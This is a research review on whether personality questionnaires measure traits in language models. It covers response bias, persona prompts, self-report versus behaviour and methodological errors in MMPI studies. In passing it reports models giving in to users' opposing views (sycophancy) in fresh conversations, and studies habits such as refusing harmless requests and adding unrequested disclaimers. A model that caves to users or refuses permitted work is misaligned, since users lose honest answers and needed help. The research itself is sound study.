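They chose the name because they think the dimension is partly about how readily a model claims to have feelings and bodily sensations. To test this, they asked the models to answer as a typical human. If models disagree about an item because only some of them will claim an inner life, they should disagree less when answering as someone else. The researchers built a score from the items on which disagreement fell, and it correlated with the Pinocchio dimension at 0.86.

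They also had three psychology interns, who did not know the hypothesis, rate 289 of the items on six properties. Items about inner life tended to be linked to the high end of the dimension and socially desirable items to the low end, and social desirability had the larger effect. Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were linked to the dimension. The interns did not rate the direction of keying, so some of the unexplained variation could be the response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured.

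Two models from the same developer sometimes scored far apart on this dimension. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro −10.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.5. A researcher who gave these models only an empathy questionnaire might have reported that they differed in empathy.

### Better models and assigned characters

The strongest evidence in favour of using human inventories on models is that more capable models show less response bias. Averaged over the personality and risk measures in Meyer and colleagues' study, bias was 0.23 for proprietary models, 0.48 for open-weight ones and 0.09 for the average human profile. The proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion.

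Size alone made less difference. Among the open-weight models, larger ones were slightly less biased, but the correlations were weak and none was statistically significant. Half of the models had no more than 7.5 billion parameters, so the 81% to 90% may not hold for the assistants most people use. For the ten proprietary models, the correlation between forward and reverse-keyed answers was weaker than for the rest, but still positive. Ten models are too few for a firm estimate, as the researchers say, and some came from the same developer.

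Bias might also be easier to remove than it looks. Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned towards the upper end of the scale and others towards the lower, and that each model's lean was fairly stable. This doesn't fit the common explanation that post-training rewards agreement, which would make models say yes to everything. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise reports that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no" on logic questions. It adds that researchers can often correct for such preferences by calibration, which means estimating a model's overall preference for an answer and subtracting it.

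Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half of an inventory's items, so that "strongly agree" is sometimes at the top and sometimes at the bottom. Nobody had tested this when they proposed it. Correcting the bias would make the trait estimate more accurate, but it couldn't create differences in the trait between models if there were none.

Results differ when a prompt assigns the model a character. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gave the 44-item Big Five Inventory to 11 models playing assigned characters. Average alpha for the five traits ranged from 0.79 to 0.86, about the same as in American college students. Serapio-García and colleagues' reliability results are more informative, because they used the same nearly balanced inventory as Meyer and colleagues. Response bias pushes alpha towards zero on a balanced inventory, so it can't explain why the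 larger instruction-tuned models answered so consistently in character.

The same questionnaire can therefore measure the shyness of a librarian the model is prompted to play without measuring anything comparable in the default assistant. Sühr and colleagues got poorer results with their 100 characters, so questionnaires may not measure prompted characters reliably for every model and test. They suggest their results may have been poorer because the longer inventory works better, or because the PaLM models that Serapio-García and colleagues tested were better at playing a range of people.

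Meyer and colleagues tested only default behaviour, which they consider the most relevant to how people use a model. That is reasonable for a study of assistants, but extending their conclusion to simulated survey respondents would require a separate test.

### Differences that remain after removing bias

Models might still have individual dispositions that personality inventories miss. To look for them, Kriegmair and Wulff had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including how exciting, how moral and how masculine or feminine each word seemed. The models made each rating five times, which produced 74.9 million ratings. Wulff is also one of the three researchers behind the study of 56 models, so the two results don't come from researchers with opposing views.

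The researchers divided each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + consensus on the word + the model's bias + the model's own view of the word + noise

For example, suppose the average rating on a nine-point scale of excitement is 5, and models on average rate "thunder" one point higher. If one model generally rates words half a point above average, its expected rating for "thunder" is 6.5. If it consistently rates "thunder" 7.5, the extra point is specific to how that model rates that word.

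Such individual views accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, from 4.8% for ratings of how pleasant words are to 34.0% for ratings of how masculine or feminine they are. In simulated data without individual views, the figure stayed below 0.033%. A model's peculiarities on one scale were also easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other 13 than from those of other models. In this limited sense, each of the ten models had an individuality that neither response bias nor noise could explain.

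Calling this a personality would be a mistake. Rating "thunder" as unusually exciting is a judgement about a word, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether such judgements persist in context or affect what a model does. Their method may also discard part of personality. A model that rates everything as slightly immoral could be a severe moral judge, but the analysis would count its severity as bias.

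*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) is more favourable to questionnaires. The researchers gave models standard psychological instruments in Chinese and English, in repeated runs with fixed instructions, and counted refusals to answer as results. They found profiles specific to each model on top of a shared pattern of helpful, self-controlled answers, but they warn against treating these regularities as internal psychological states. Recording refusals is a sensible addition, since declining to rate its own sadness, for example, is part of how a model responds. But Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is also fairly stable, so a reproducible and distinctive profile could still consist largely of bias.

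### What result would settle the question

To show that a questionnaire measures a trait in default assistants, a study would need a large sample of capable models from many developers and a balanced inventory on which forward and reverse-keyed answers had a clearly negative correlation. At a correlation of −0.7, the share of bias would be 15%, about as low as in people. The models should also rank in the same order on both halves of the inventory, and that order should stay the same when the prompt changes.

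The items would have to be new. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), which examined models' knowledge of both items and scoring, reports that most of the models it tested were already familiar with widely used inventories. A model that recognizes a reverse-keyed item could use what it has learned about the test to answer consistently in both directions, and so pass the check meant to expose bias. Researchers would also have to match the two ends of each item for social desirability. It is harder to pick the more flattering answer when the choice is between "I plan carefully" and "I adapt quickly" than when it is between "I plan carefully" and "I waste my time".

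If human traits passed these tests and stayed separate from one another, that would be good evidence that human inventories measure differences between assistants. If they failed while a balanced test of model-specific constructs passed, the evidence would favour Zierahn and colleagues' call for new categories. The habits that Zhao and colleagues found in agents' records, such as how regularly a model states its plans, would be good candidates for that test.

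Even if both kinds of test failed, it could be because nobody had found the right questions. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the instruments are at fault or models have no stable dispositions, and they caution against concluding too soon that models have none.

Serapio-García and colleagues already have answers to all 300 items from models prompted to play characters. A researcher with access to those answers could calculate the correlation between forward and reverse-keyed items without questioning a model again. A strongly negative correlation would confirm that the inventory detects assigned traits in those models, but it would not settle whether the inventory measures a trait in the default assistant.

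## Whether a model's answers predict its behaviour

A company that wants a model to give financial advice needs to know whether a model that scores as cautious on a questionnaire will also be careful with a client's savings. If questionnaire scores predict how models behave, developers could screen each new model with a few hundred questions. Otherwise, the scores have little practical use, even when the questionnaire is free of response bias.

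Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested this on 12 post-trained models, from small Llama and Qwen models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. It also did four tasks adapted from research on people:

- To measure risk-taking, the researchers used a card game. The model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would earn points and others would lose them.
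- To measure social bias, they had the model match words such as "good" and "bad" with the names of two social groups, such as typically White and typically Black names.
- To measure honesty, they asked factual questions and had the model rate its confidence twice, once with its answer and once on review. They compared the first rating with the model's accuracy and the two ratings with each other.
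- To measure sycophancy, they asked for the model's view of a moral dilemma, then presented the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. They counted how often the model switched sides.

The predictions about the models' behaviour came from research on people. For example, agreeable people tend to conform more, and people with strong self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. Each model took the full set of tests 27 times, under different system prompts and temperatures.

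Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, where chance would give 50%. Some of the larger models did better. Counting every link, significant or not, 64% ran in the human direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Only the Qwen figure was clearly better than chance, and with twelve models tested, one such result could be luck.

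### Changing what a model says about itself

Han and colleagues then prompted the models to adopt an agreeable or a self-regulated persona, and checked whether they could tell from the results which runs had included the persona. They could tell easily from the questionnaires, because the models reported much more of the assigned trait. They mostly could not tell from the tasks, where the agreeable persona had a weak and inconsistent link with sycophancy and the self-regulated persona had no detectable link with risk-taking.

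The self-regulated persona also affected other scores. It raised reported conscientiousness more than it raised self-regulation, and it lowered reported agreeableness and openness.

Persona prompts can affect how models behave in a longer exchange. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, had pairs of models negotiate a dispute that people had negotiated in 248 recorded conversations. A buyer and a seller argue over a jersey and try to agree on a refund, the removal of bad reviews and an apology. The researchers gave the models personalities drawn from the range found among the human negotiators.

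In all three models the researchers tested, more agreeable negotiators got worse results. In people, no trait predicted the result. Neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, but none of the models showed this pattern. The set-up may partly explain the effect of agreeableness. A negotiator's score depends on how much each issue matters to it, and the researchers made an apology matter more to agreeable models.

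An assigned personality can therefore change how a character negotiates, as it changed the social media posts in Serapio-García and colleagues' study. But a simulated negotiator that behaves in line with its assigned personality may be a poor substitute for a person with the same traits.

### Why a broad trait says little about a single act

Broad traits only weakly predict single acts in people too. Whether a shy man speaks up at a party depends on who is there, how tired he is and whether anyone asks him a question. In a follow-up paper, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Rafal Kocielnik, Han and the rest of the original team asked whether they had used the wrong psychological theory. They write that the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20 in people.

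A trait shows more clearly in a person's average behaviour. Suppose a trait has a correlation of *r* with each of *k* acts, and the acts have nothing in common except the trait. Its correlation with the average of those acts is:

correlation with the average = *r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²)

If a trait correlates 0.20 with a single act, it correlates 0.71 with the average of 25 acts. Han and colleagues tested each task separately, so their Big Five results did not benefit from averaging.

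Kocielnik and colleagues did not add more tasks. They turned instead to the Theory of Planned Behavior, which concerns specific acts. According to the theory, people's behaviour follows from their intentions, and an intention depends on three things:

- attitude, or whether the person thinks the act is a good idea
- subjective norm, or whether the person feels that others expect it
- perceived behavioural control, or whether the person feels able to do it

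A woman will probably intend to go running tomorrow if she thinks running is good for her, her friends expect her to come and she believes she can get up in time. People's intentions correlate with their behaviour at about 0.47, so they account for about 22% of its variation. A broad trait that correlates with behaviour at 0.20 accounts for 4%.

The Theory of Planned Behavior calls for very specific questions, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this particular game. With a Big Five item, researchers might instead ask whether the model sees itself as cautious.

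### One conversation or two

Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models both kinds of questionnaire and the four tasks from the first study. For each task they described two policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains in the card game. They asked each model about its attitude and intentions towards each policy, then scored how well its behaviour fitted that policy. The task came either in the same conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, or in a new one. No prompt told the models to be consistent.

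The table shows the average correlations between questionnaire answers and behaviour. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour in one version of the experiment matched its behaviour in the other.

| Task and questionnaire measure | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (attitude) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy (intention) | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
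| Risk-taking (intention) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias (intention) | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Without the implicit bias task, the average correlation within one conversation was 0.40, close to the human figure for intentions. For the Big Five, the average on the same three tasks was no higher than 0.07. Only three of the 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a task were statistically significant, no more than chance would produce, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected. Unreliable scores can't explain this, because Cronbach's alpha averaged 0.61 to 0.72 for the four traits the team used, and reliability that low would weaken a correlation without removing it.

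The comparison favours the specific questions, because they name the policy that the researchers used to score the behaviour. They did this deliberately to test whether specific questions help, so the result supports asking about the behaviour of interest more than it supports the Theory of Planned Behavior in particular.

For nine of the 11 models, the overall link between answers and behaviour disappeared or reversed when the task came in a new conversation. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link. For Qwen3-235B, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

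In the sycophancy task, several models almost never gave in to the user just after answering questions about independent judgement. In a new conversation, they gave in 75% to 100% of the time, even though their answers to the questionnaire had stayed fairly similar. The questions seem to have acted as a hint about how to behave. A safety tester who asked a model about sycophancy and then tested it in the same conversation could conclude that a sycophantic model was independent.

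The negative correlations for implicit bias may come from the scoring, which is a simpler explanation than models becoming more prejudiced when they state an intention to be fair. The two policies were to sort words without bias and to sort them quickly and intuitively. If a model endorses the unbiased policy but gives the same stereotyped answers under either policy, its behaviour will fit the policy it rejected, and that alone would produce a strong negative correlation. When the researchers compared changes in intention with changes in the bias itself, the correlation was only 0.16.

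Honesty is the most promising result, because most of the correlation remained when the conversation changed. The researchers still call it provisional. The two honesty policies, stating well-calibrated confidence and keeping confidence steady, aren't opposites, so the researchers could not properly check whether a general style of answering had produced the correlation.

The researchers also gave the models 30 descriptions of characters. The models' self-reports usually became more consistent from one conversation to the next, but the link between self-reports and behaviour did not return in any of the nine models.

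### Comparing models instead of runs

The main correlations in the follow-up, like the model-by-model percentages in the first study, compare different runs of the same model. The researchers were asking whether a model behaves more cautiously on runs in which it describes itself as more cautious. But these runs, like the repeated answers that Peereboom and colleagues collected from each model, may not differ enough in a trait to show what the trait predicts.

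Kocielnik and colleagues compare the 11 models' averages in an appendix. Models that scored higher on neuroticism took fewer risks, as the researchers expected from studies of people. But models that scored higher on openness showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what they expected. The researchers still conclude that self-reports can help people choose between models. That conclusion is too strong, because there are only 11 models and, of two of the clearest results, one matched the researchers' expectations and the other contradicted them.

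A third study does compare models with one another, and it also replaces the human traits. When a model's Big Five answers don't match its behaviour, the two likely explanations are that human traits don't describe how models differ and that models are poor at describing themselves in any terms. Researchers can help separate these explanations by changing the traits and keeping the questionnaire format.

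Juan Manuel Contreras, an independent researcher, did this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers nobody asked for and agreeing too readily with users. The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered each item 30 times. Factor analysis of the 240 items that used an agreement scale produced five model-specific constructs:

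- responsiveness (adapts to the user, organizes its answers, engages)
- deference (keeps to the request, withholds judgement)
- guardedness (is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests)
- boldness (is original, confident and opinionated)
- verbosity (adds disclaimers, introductions and offers of more help)

The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards. Alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor, and the same five factors appeared when Contreras analysed each half of the runs separately.

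He then sent each model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 answers. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the answers on the five qualities, and three language models rated all of them as judges. The table shows how the three sources correlate across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
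| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judge models agreed fairly well about which models showed more of most qualities, so the models differ in ways observers can recognize. The models' self-descriptions were almost unrelated to those differences.

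The clearest example is guardedness, where models' questionnaire scores had a correlation of −0.14 with human ratings. The ratings were reliable enough for a perfect questionnaire to reach about 0.78. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

Verbosity was a partial exception. Because the ratings were less reliable, the correlation of 0.40 was about 71% of the highest that could be expected. But the estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.70), and the models' verbosity scores barely predicted how many words they wrote.

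The human ratings of responsiveness suggest that the questionnaire did not work, but a developer who had only the language-model judges' ratings would see a correlation of 0.53 and think that it did. This is a reason for caution about using language models as judges. However, the difference between the two correlations was only narrowly significant, and Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons.

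### Borrowed words or poor self-description

Contreras concludes that human vocabulary does not explain the gap between models' answers and their behaviour, because the gap remained when he used concepts drawn from models' own habits. This is good evidence against the idea that better items alone would close the gap, but weaker evidence that models can't describe themselves at all.

One reason for caution is that two kinds of item he used for the same habits ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. One kind was the agreement items, and the other described a situation with four possible responses. At least one kind must therefore be measuring something other than the habits. Models might describe themselves better in a format that nobody has tried, such as predicting their reply to a particular request.

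The study is also a preprint by one person, and 25 models is a small sample, especially since several came from the same developers. Contreras estimates that he would need about 50 models to confirm a correlation of 0.40. He measured behaviour with only 20 requests. In the study's favour, he registered his plan before collecting data, and the confidence interval for the average correlation with human ratings had an upper limit of 0.18, which rules out a moderate correlation.

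Pointing out contradictions between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour is less informative. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits and compared the results with well-known failures. They argue that invented facts undermine models' ratings of themselves as precise, and that failures by agents contradict their ratings of themselves as obedient. But a model that sometimes invents facts can still be more precise than other models. To find out whether self-ratings of precision are informative, researchers would have to measure precision in the same models and compare that ranking with the self-rated one.

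### What users notice

People who use a chatbot may care more about how it comes across than about its score on a task. In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o. They gave each chatbot one of five jobs, such as interviewing job applicants or planning a trip, and used five adjectives, such as "extremely kind", to set one Big Five trait very high or very low. The chatbots answered three Big Five questionnaires. Then 500 people each talked to one chatbot and rated its personality.

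The three questionnaires agreed closely, with an average correlation of about 0.85, but they agreed much less with the users. The correlation with the users was 0.58 for agreeableness, 0.33 for neuroticism and between 0.20 and 0.24 for the other three traits. It also depended on the chatbot's task. For extraversion, the correlation was 0.40 when the chatbot helped with problems in public service and 0.03 when it offered emotional support.

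Some of this disagreement is probably due to the study's design. Only one person rated each chatbot, after a short conversation, and one stranger's opinion is not very reliable. Contreras had a median of 37 human ratings for each model. The chatbots also answered the questionnaires outside their jobs, where they had mainly their assigned adjectives to guide their answers. Close agreement between the questionnaires may mean only that GPT-4o interpreted those adjectives the same way three times.

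The chatbots' self-reported traits also correlated only weakly with users' ratings of the experience, at no more than 0.17 in either direction. The personality that users perceived correlated much more strongly with those ratings. When chatbots planned trips, perceived conscientiousness correlated at 0.76 with the quality of the experience. However, the same person gave both ratings, so users who enjoyed the conversation may have been generous on both.

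For researchers who treat personality as an impression, as Heppner does, these results are a reason to ask users about a chatbot's personality instead of asking the chatbot. Zou and colleagues similarly recommend assessing a chatbot's personality in the job it is meant to do.

### What each view can claim

Supporters of human personality tests can fairly object that nobody has tested broad traits in a way that suits them. A better study would give a balanced inventory to many models, observe each one in dozens of different situations and compare its trait scores with its average behaviour. The Big Five might do better in such a study. For now, supporters can claim that an assigned personality affects how a character writes and negotiates, but they can't recommend a Big Five score as a guide to what the default assistant will do.

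Researchers who want new concepts can no longer assume that replacing the concepts will make questionnaires work. The agreement between human raters and judge models is a better argument for new concepts, as are the habits that Zhao and colleagues found in agents' records. Both suggest that models differ in ways that researchers can name and measure by observing their behaviour. A concept such as guardedness may be useful even if asking a model how guarded it is does not produce a useful answer.

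Machine-learning researchers are less affected, because they mostly study personas through behaviour and internal activations. But the persona-prompt results in Han and colleagues' study are a problem for them too. If a persona is a set of tendencies that occur together, a prompt for agreeableness might be expected to change both a model's self-descriptions and how readily it gives in to users. The prompt reliably changed only the self-descriptions. The sycophancy results in the follow-up also suggest that researchers should test persona vectors against behaviour in a new conversation, without first asking the model about the trait.

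## Mistakes made when one discipline works alone

Anyone with access to a language model can give it a personality questionnaire in an afternoon, but showing that the scores mean something takes much longer. Psychologists' associations have published standards for doing this. In 2024, Löhn and colleagues, from an information systems institute in Braunschweig, turned those standards into seven requirements for testing models and graded 25 studies from June 2022 to September 2023. The table shows the grade counts.

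| Requirement | Studies it applied to | Not mentioned | Mentioned, but no action | Tested or acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scores are reliable | 25 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| The test is valid for its intended use | 25 | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| The format suits the model | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| The model has not seen the test in training | 25 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| The test is valid for every model compared | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
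| Translations are valid | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Others can see and repeat the procedure | 25 | 2 | 2 | 21 |

The most serious gap is in validity, which 18 of the 25 studies did not test. No study earned the top grade on every requirement, although a single piece of favourable evidence for a requirement was enough to earn it. The last row looks better than it is, since only two studies fully met that requirement. The others fell short mainly because they used commercial models, and a company can withdraw a version at any time.

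The team agreed on the grades in joint meetings, so the counts depend on one group's judgement, and they cover only the field's first months. Some later researchers were more careful. For example, Zierahn and colleagues assessed the content validity of their items, and Contreras registered his plan before collecting data. But these are among the better studies, so they don't show that typical practice improved.

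Researchers keep reproducing some human results with a model and then arguing that it could stand in for people more broadly, according to the blog post *Validating language models as study participants*. Its author is one of four researchers who examined the use of models in place of survey respondents.

### Common errors in testing models

One error is to treat consistent answers as proof that a test is valid. Setting a model's temperature to zero can make its answers almost perfectly repeatable, whatever the questionnaire measures. Internal consistency isn't enough either. Contreras's questionnaire was highly reliable but failed to predict how people rated the models' behaviour.

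Researchers also count repeated runs of one model as separate individuals. Seventeen of the 25 studies tested only GPT-3 or its successors, so asking the same model many times was an easy way to enlarge a sample. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports how people and GPT-4o mini rated the morality of cutting off an old man's beard to shame him. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8 for people and 0.04 for GPT-4o mini. A thousand more runs would estimate GPT-4o mini's answer very precisely, but would give no information about how models differ from one another.

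Comparing a model's score with human norms causes a different problem. Clinical questionnaires often report T-scores, which place a raw score relative to a comparison group:

T = 50 + 10 × (raw score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model has a raw score of 12 on a depression scale, on which people average 8 and other models average 14, both with a standard deviation of 4. Its T-score is 60 relative to people, which a clinician might call raised, but an unremarkable 45 relative to other models. Neither T-score is evidence that the scale measures depression in a model. Löhn and colleagues advise against comparing models' scores with people's for now, because the attribute may not be the same in both.

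Test items that were in the training data can make a model look more capable than it is. Löhn and colleagues give an example from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 had this ability, based on a well-known task in which a container holds something a person wouldn't expect. Tomer Ullman then made trivial changes to the task and got the opposite result. Schröder and colleagues describe later research in which models' answers didn't take into account that a container was transparent, so anyone could see what was inside.

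Rewriting the items helps, but a rewritten test needs new evidence of validity. Nine of the 25 studies changed their material to avoid this problem, but only one showed that the change was harmless. In that study, answers to the original and reworded items correlated, and the total scores did not differ significantly.

The last common error is to use clinical labels for patterns of answers. A model can score high on a depression scale for reasons unrelated to depression. Two recent papers show how researchers can make this error even when they know the objections.

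### MindShift and the depressed prompt

In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) gave language models the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a set of 567 true-or-false statements used to assess personality and mental disorders. They chose 15 scales, including anxiety, depression and anger, along with three that check how honestly and carefully someone has answered.

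The researchers started with 100 short character descriptions. They added to each a passage written for one of the 15 scales. The passage was either a strong version, a weak version or one meant to lower the score. The strong passage for depression begins "I feel like I have severe depression" and mentions tears, guilt and suicidal thoughts. The model then judged each statement in the inventory as true or false of the character.

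In large instruction-tuned models, the strong passages raised the score on the matching scale 98% to 100% of the time, and the opposite passages lowered it 95% to 97% of the time. The team concluded that the MMPI is "a valid tool for assessing personality traits in large language models".

When a language model is prompted to play a depressed character, a high score on a depression inventory doesn't show that the model itself is depressed. The inventory items restate the prompt's description in other words, so the model's agreement shows that it understood both texts and followed its instructions. An actor given the same description could also score high, and a psychiatrist would not use that score to diagnose the actor. At most, the experiment supports a claim about prompted characters, not about the default assistant.

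Even the claim about characters needs more support, because the researchers scored each passage only on its matching scale. If the depression passage raised anxiety and anger scores just as much, the inventory might only be separating miserable characters from contented ones. That would be a failure of discriminant validity, which Serapio-García and colleagues did test.

The passages also needed a psychologist's review. The one meant to lower anxiety describes someone self-centred, rude and cynical. A calm person need not be any of these, and the MMPI has separate scales for cynicism and antisocial behaviour. To check the passages, the team had another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, rank them by how well they fitted.

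The inventory's own checks were more useful. The instruction-tuned version of Falcon 7B answered "true" 96% of the time, so the researchers excluded it from their validity analysis. Later in the paper, though, they interpret its scores, noting that it scored higher than the base version on fears, obsessiveness and social discomfort, and suggesting that the tuning may have amplified these traits. But its scores fell in the raised range on 13 of the 15 scales, which is easier to explain by its tendency to answer "true" to almost everything.

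Vasiliuk and colleagues also report that models with higher depression scores changed their answers more often when the wording of a request varied from polite to rude. The correlation was 0.78 on one set of questions, but on a second set the answers stayed consistent. The reported p-value would match a sample of about 11 models.

Instruction tuning could explain this correlation better than anything like mood. Gemma-2 9B's depression score fell from 63 to 45 after instruction tuning, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 58 to 44. Base models follow instructions less reliably, so they may be more likely to accept odd statements about a character and to change their answers when a request is reworded. If the sample included both kinds of model, the depression score could measure how much training a model had received.

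The team acknowledges that nobody knows how a model *should* respond to such a test, and says the work is not meant to diagnose anything. But that makes it harder to justify calling the test valid.

### A diagnosis in the title

In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models established Russian versions of 11 questionnaires, on subjects including personality, anxiety, depression, hostility and attachment. They repeated each test at several temperatures. Using established versions avoids one of the problems described in Löhn and colleagues' review.

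The paper's title and text don't match. Near the start, the researchers say their "psychological profiles" are patterns of answers, not evidence of traits in the human sense. At the end, they call terms such as "depression" metaphorical when applied to a model. In between, they describe one model as having a "complete absence of symptoms" and four others as having a consistent neurotic profile. A reader who sees only the title or a chart of the results will miss the disclaimers.

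The team also asked the models to explain their answers. o4-mini wrote that it had no real self on which to base a preference and "resorted to a universal solution — always '1'". Scoring the questionnaire would still turn those answers into a symptom score. The researchers rightly warn that a model's explanation may not describe how it produced the answer, but this one is at least a reason to check for identical answers before interpreting the score.

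One result sounds like a finding from human psychology. Scores on the symptom scales varied more between runs than scores on the personality scales, and in people, too, symptoms are less stable than traits. But the researchers measured variation relative to the average score:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / average × 100%

If two scales both have a standard deviation of 2 points, but one averages 2 and the other 50, their coefficients of variation are 100% and 4%. A scale on which models usually score near zero will therefore look unstable. The highest coefficient for DeepSeek-R1 was 223.6%, which is what five runs would give if four scored zero and one did not. The researchers acknowledge that some of the largest values come from scales with very low averages, so the resemblance to human symptoms may come partly from the formula.

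Fedorinina and colleagues then asked whether chatbots come to resemble their users. Fifteen people filled in the questionnaires and had the chatbot they regularly used do the same. For each person, the researchers correlated the two sets of scores across 40 scales. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.88.

The 40 scales are not independent observations, and a positive correlation is likely even between strangers, because most people score low on some scales, such as severe symptoms, and higher on others. To show that a chatbot resembles its own user, the researchers would have to show that the user's scores match that chatbot's more closely than they match those of other people's chatbots. Even a closer match might come from the chatbots' memory functions, which can keep information about a user from earlier conversations. These problems occurred even though one of the five researchers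 is from a psychological institution, the Moscow Institute of Psychoanalysis.

### What psychologists can overlook

Psychologists who work without machine-learning expertise make other mistakes, especially when they use models in place of human participants. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, identifies six fallacies. The journal version, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, has the same six in slightly different words:

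- **Equating token prediction with human intelligence.** A model can write "I am worried" because the words are likely in that context, without having an opinion or a feeling to report.
- **Treating a model as the average human.** Developers train models to be accurate and helpful, and GPT-4 did better than people at recognizing irony and at some probability problems.
- **Treating agreement as explanation.** A model and a person can give the same answers for different reasons.
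- **Anthropomorphizing the model.** Some researchers have claimed that a model can act as only one participant, although it can play a teenager or a pensioner depending on the prompt.
- **Essentializing identities.** Telling a model to answer as a "Black woman" assumes that the label determines a set of answers.
- **Substituting model data for human evidence.** A researcher needs human data to find out whether a model's answers match people's, and that defeats the purpose of replacing them.

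The case against the last fallacy is the most persuasive, because it holds whatever one believes about machine minds. The case against the first depends partly on a philosophical claim that a functionalist would dispute. The third and fourth fallacies matter most for personality tests on the models themselves.

Lin also points out technical details, such as the format of the prompt, that someone used to human participants could miss. Adding "let's think step by step" improved models' performance on reasoning tasks but did not improve people's. A psychologist might include such a phrase, assuming it was harmless, and change the result.

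Results also depend on the model version. When researchers had models play American and South Korean adults, GPT-4 reproduced the cultural differences in Big Five scores, while GPT-3.5's answers showed no clear pattern. A conclusion about "language models" based on either version alone would have been wrong for the other. Companies can change a model without announcing it or changing the version name.

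A psychologist working alone may overlook post-training, because users see only the finished assistant. They might then attribute an assistant's high agreeableness and low neuroticism to the human writing it learned from, when post-training may have produced them. Comparing the assistant with its base model, as Lin recommends, would help separate the two influences.

Schröder and colleagues, who include both computer scientists and a psychologist, tested the claim that models could replace human participants. Earlier researchers had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings, and some had taken this as a sign that the claim was true. Knowledge of machine learning gives reason to doubt it. Schröder and colleagues expected a model to respond to new text according to how closely its *wording* resembles the training data, even when the meaning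 is different. They therefore changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios with small edits to the wording. The table shows the average ratings for three of them, with negative numbers for immoral acts.

| Change to the scenario | People, before and after | GPT-4o mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him becomes to "shave" him | −2.94, 0.48 | −3.90, −3.82 |
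| Closing a lift before an elderly "neighbor" gets in becomes an elderly "mosquito" | −2.36, 1.22 | −3.47, −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying "things for themselves" becomes "food for their children" | 2.56, −0.32 | 3.70, 3.81 |

GPT-4o mini did respond to some changes. It judged a character much less harshly when "broke the hand" of a wounded fighter became "took the hand". It is also a small model from 2024, and newer models may handle such changes better. Still, a correlation of 0.95 on published scenarios was poor evidence about new scenarios, which most experiments need. The team found discrepancies even in Centaur, a model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

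### When both fields bring their weaknesses

Working together might not remove these errors. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest argue that each field has bad habits the other could make worse. According to the Association for Psychological Science's introduction to the journal issue, *What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?*, combining "two shaky foundations" does not produce a stable one. Van Rooij and Guest criticize psychologists for weak theories, for neglecting formal and computational skills, and for relying too much on running tasks and testing for effects. They criticize AI researchers for mistaking the systems they build for theories of the mind, or even for minds.

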